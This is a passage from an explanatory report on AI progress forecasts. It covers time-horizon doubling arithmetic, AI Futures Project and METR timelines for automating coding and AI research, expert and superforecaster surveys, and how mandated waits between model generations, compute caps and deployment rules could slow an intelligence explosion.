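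Progress is already ahead of the 2029 baseline. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours, so AI is 2.6 doublings away from a one-month horizon. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach that horizon in about September 2027. If compute growth halved immediately and the model were right, each doubling would take 7.2 months and the date would be about June 2028. Delays are much shorter for milestones that AI is close to reaching, because less growth remains to be slowed.

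### When AI takes over coding

The forecasting group AI Futures Project tries to model the whole sequence from coding tools to superintelligence. Its main early milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because the group expected AI to help less before that point.

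New evidence soon brought the date closer again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, shortened the group's timelines slightly further. It also added two ways of forecasting coding automation that do not start from time horizons, one based on how much AI speeds up work and one based on revenue.

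The original method is very sensitive to how hard each successive doubling of the time horizon is. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this parameter alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. To see why, suppose full automation of coding requires a time horizon of 125 working years, or 250,000 hours. Getting there from 27 hours in November 2026 takes 13.2 doublings, the first lasting 3.6 months.

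| Length of each later doubling | Months needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the last | 27 | February 2029 |
| Always the same | 47 | October 2030 |
| 10% longer than the last | 90 | May 2034 |

The date of transformative AI depends heavily on the shape of growth, because small differences build up over 13 doublings. The required horizon matters less, since transformative AI would arrive only a year earlier on the steady path if 12.5 working years were enough.

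METR's February model has 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. A smaller model makes it easier to see what drives the result, but it can also leave out a constraint that matters. METR's date of about 2032 is for AI doing 99% of AI research and development, which includes far more than coding. Neither model's date is a forecast of transformative AI, because automated research would still have to produce broadly capable systems and businesses would have to use them.

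### What forecasters expect

Forecasters in surveys give later dates or low probabilities. In METR's 2025 pilot study, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) gave 8%.

METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores are now rising 1.9 times as fast as before (1.4 times with all developers included), which suggests a similar speed-up in the growth of the company's effective compute. This is part of the way to a threefold acceleration, and reaching that by 2029 looks more plausible now than it did when METR ran the study. However, the estimate does not show whether progress is still speeding up.

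*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, asked when AI would reach a much broader milestone, outperforming 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert predicted 2050 and the median superforecaster predicted 2047.

Those answers are about two decades later than Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder. The two forecasts are compatible, because code is easy to check, whereas the broader milestone depends on the occupation in which AI improves most slowly. But if coding automation started an intelligence explosion, a gap of 20 years would be hard to explain. The survey medians make more sense if most respondents expect research, data or some hard-to-automate human tasks to keep progress fairly gradual.

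Chan and colleagues are closer to the AI Futures Project on when AI could automate research. They cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI can complete AI research projects that last months. But they doubt that even superhuman AI would necessarily speed up technological progress much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would have to set up supply chains for specialised materials, and both would have to comply with regulation. Someone who accepts both points could expect automated AI research before 2030 and a transformed economy much later.

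### Deliberate limits on speed

Amodei's proposed wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one would also delay transformative AI. In the earlier example, each generation was 50% better than the last and the time round the loop fell from three months to one. A thousandfold improvement takes 17 generations (1.5^17 is about 985), or 27 months without waits. Sixteen waits of two to three months, one between each generation and the next, would raise the total to between 59 and 75 months, a delay of about three to four years.

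The delay depends on what counts as "much stronger". If only every fourth generation qualified, each qualifying generation would be about five times as good as the previous one. There would be four waits instead of sixteen, and the total would be 35 to 39 months. Developers would have a reason to release many small improvements that stay below the threshold, so the law would need a measure of capability that adds up gains over time.

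A waiting period has the largest proportional effect when the loop is fast. If each generation took three months to build, the 17 generations would take 51 months without waits and 83 to 99 months with them, so the rule would less than double the total time. In the faster example, the rule more than doubles it. A fixed wait is therefore a fairly mild restriction at today's pace, but it would slow progress proportionally more if an explosion began.

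Limiting compute instead would have less certain effects. If a government stopped a company from adding chips, the company would be in the bottom row of the first table. Its effective compute could still rise a thousandfold in about six years if better algorithms made up for the missing chips, but it might never rise that much if improving algorithms required ever larger experiments. A government would need to know which case applied to predict the effect of a cap. Chan and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider requiring companies to report how far training runs, compute and hard-to-automate tasks hold back their progress. They also argue that governments have to prepare any limits in advance, since an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

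Rules that apply to only some developers would delay the leading companies more than the technology. If a company with a three-month lead had to wait and its rival did not, the rival could catch up after one or two waiting periods. The rules would then slow the technology only if the rival's government adopted similar rules or the rival lacked the chips to go further.

Governments can also delay the effects of AI without slowing AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues note that politics and regulation could substantially slow deployment even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration are met. A law that always requires a person to approve a loan or supervise a hospital ward would keep a human task in that part of the economy. Going by Jones and Tonetti's simulations, a few such tasks would eventually limit growth but would hardly affect it for the next 75 years if automation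 continued at its historical pace.
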